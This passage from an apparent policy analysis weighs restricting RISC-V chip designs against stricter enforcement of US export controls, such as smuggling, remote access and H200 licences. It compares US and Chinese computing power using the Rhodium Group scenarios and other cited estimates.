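Enforcing the existing controls could do far more than restricting RISC-V. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

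In its strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under the alternative, "transactional" policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers.

| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
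| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12. If the American total stayed the same, this would halve Chinese companies' computing power. A 4 per cent cut would raise the lead only to 6.25 times. Even this exaggerates the mild RISC-V case, because delaying a design doesn't remove accelerators already in use, or Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have rented, imported or smuggled.

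Smuggling alone matters much more than a few months' delay at T-Head would. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack accounts for about 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 750,000 of them, each doing about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 910C. The real mix probably includes older chips, which would change the number of GPUs but not the conclusion.

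H200 licences also affect China's supply of accelerators. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories would make in 2026. Approvals covered close to that many H200s, but most of the chips evidently did not arrive.

Rhodium's baseline is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put the American advantage in computing power at 9 to 1 in October, while Rhodium's figure for 2027 is 6 to 1. The two estimates may count different chips. The comparison with RISC-V hardly depends on the starting figure, because halving China's computing power would double the American lead from either figure.

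Rhodium thinks a mixture of the two policies is more likely than the strict scenario, partly because the American government is worried about Chinese retaliation. The government has moved somewhat towards enforcement. In November, the Commerce Department added seven companies and organisations from South-East Asia to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

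Under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 depends most on how fast Chinese chip production grows. The lead is 17-fold if production grows slowly but only 5-fold if it grows quickly. Controls on equipment and memory directly affect that growth. RISC-V becomes relevant mainly if those controls fail and China has plenty of dies and HBM.

Suppose that happened, and that accelerators made in the latest year provided half of China's computing power. A 46 per cent cut in that year's output, as in the severe case, would then reduce China's total computing power by 23 per cent and raise the American lead from 5 times to about 6.5. That would be a substantial gain for the United States, but it would still require all the affected companies to depend on RISC-V and obey the ban.

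### The best arguments for restricting RISC-V anyway

Supporters of a restriction could reply that no single control has to be decisive. Five measures that each reduced China's computing power by 3 per cent would together reduce it by 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵). But the reductions combine this way only if each measure affects something that limits China's total computing power.

The argument is stronger for engineers' time, because the people who replace a control core can't spend those months improving the compiler or the programs for matrix multiplication. Better software gets more work out of each accelerator, even when accelerators are scarce. Diverting 50 engineers for 18 months, as in the earlier example, would be a minor distraction at Huawei or Alibaba but a serious one at a start-up.

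A restriction would also take up American officials' time. BIS expected the H200 policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. A rule on RISC-V could require applications for technical meetings, code reviews and support calls, depending on how BIS wrote it. If the same officials also investigate smuggling, they would have less time for that, and the restriction could help China on balance.

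Small Chinese designers would suffer most because they are more likely to license a core than to design one and may not survive a year without a new product. But suppliers outside the seven largest shipped only 9 per cent of Chinese-designed cards in 2025. If some of them failed, larger companies could take over part of their supplies.

China could still lose something if the small companies failed. Small companies try designs that a large one might reject, and competition gives Huawei a reason to improve its software. These losses would be gradual and hard to estimate. The small companies could reduce the harm by using open-source Chinese cores, which an American rule would not take away.

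The best argument for a restriction is that RISC-V might matter more later. In the model, the severe case has no effect in late 2026 but removes almost half of output when parts are plentiful. Extensions and core designs take years to develop, so if a government waited until China had enough dies before restricting RISC-V, China might already have received the American help it needed.

However, an early restriction would give Chinese companies those years to replace the American designs and expertise they still used, much as Alibaba developed the C950 without Arm's fastest cores. The restriction would hurt American companies immediately, but most of its benefit would depend on China still needing them years later. CSET suggested supporting American work on RISC-V instead, so that American designers would gain at least as much from the standard as Chinese ones.

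BIS would have some warning before designs became the binding constraint, because SMIC would have unused capacity on its advanced processes and CXMT would have HBM that it couldn't sell to accelerator makers. In late 2026, HBM is instead in short supply, and CXMT is starting to produce HBM3E despite low yields.
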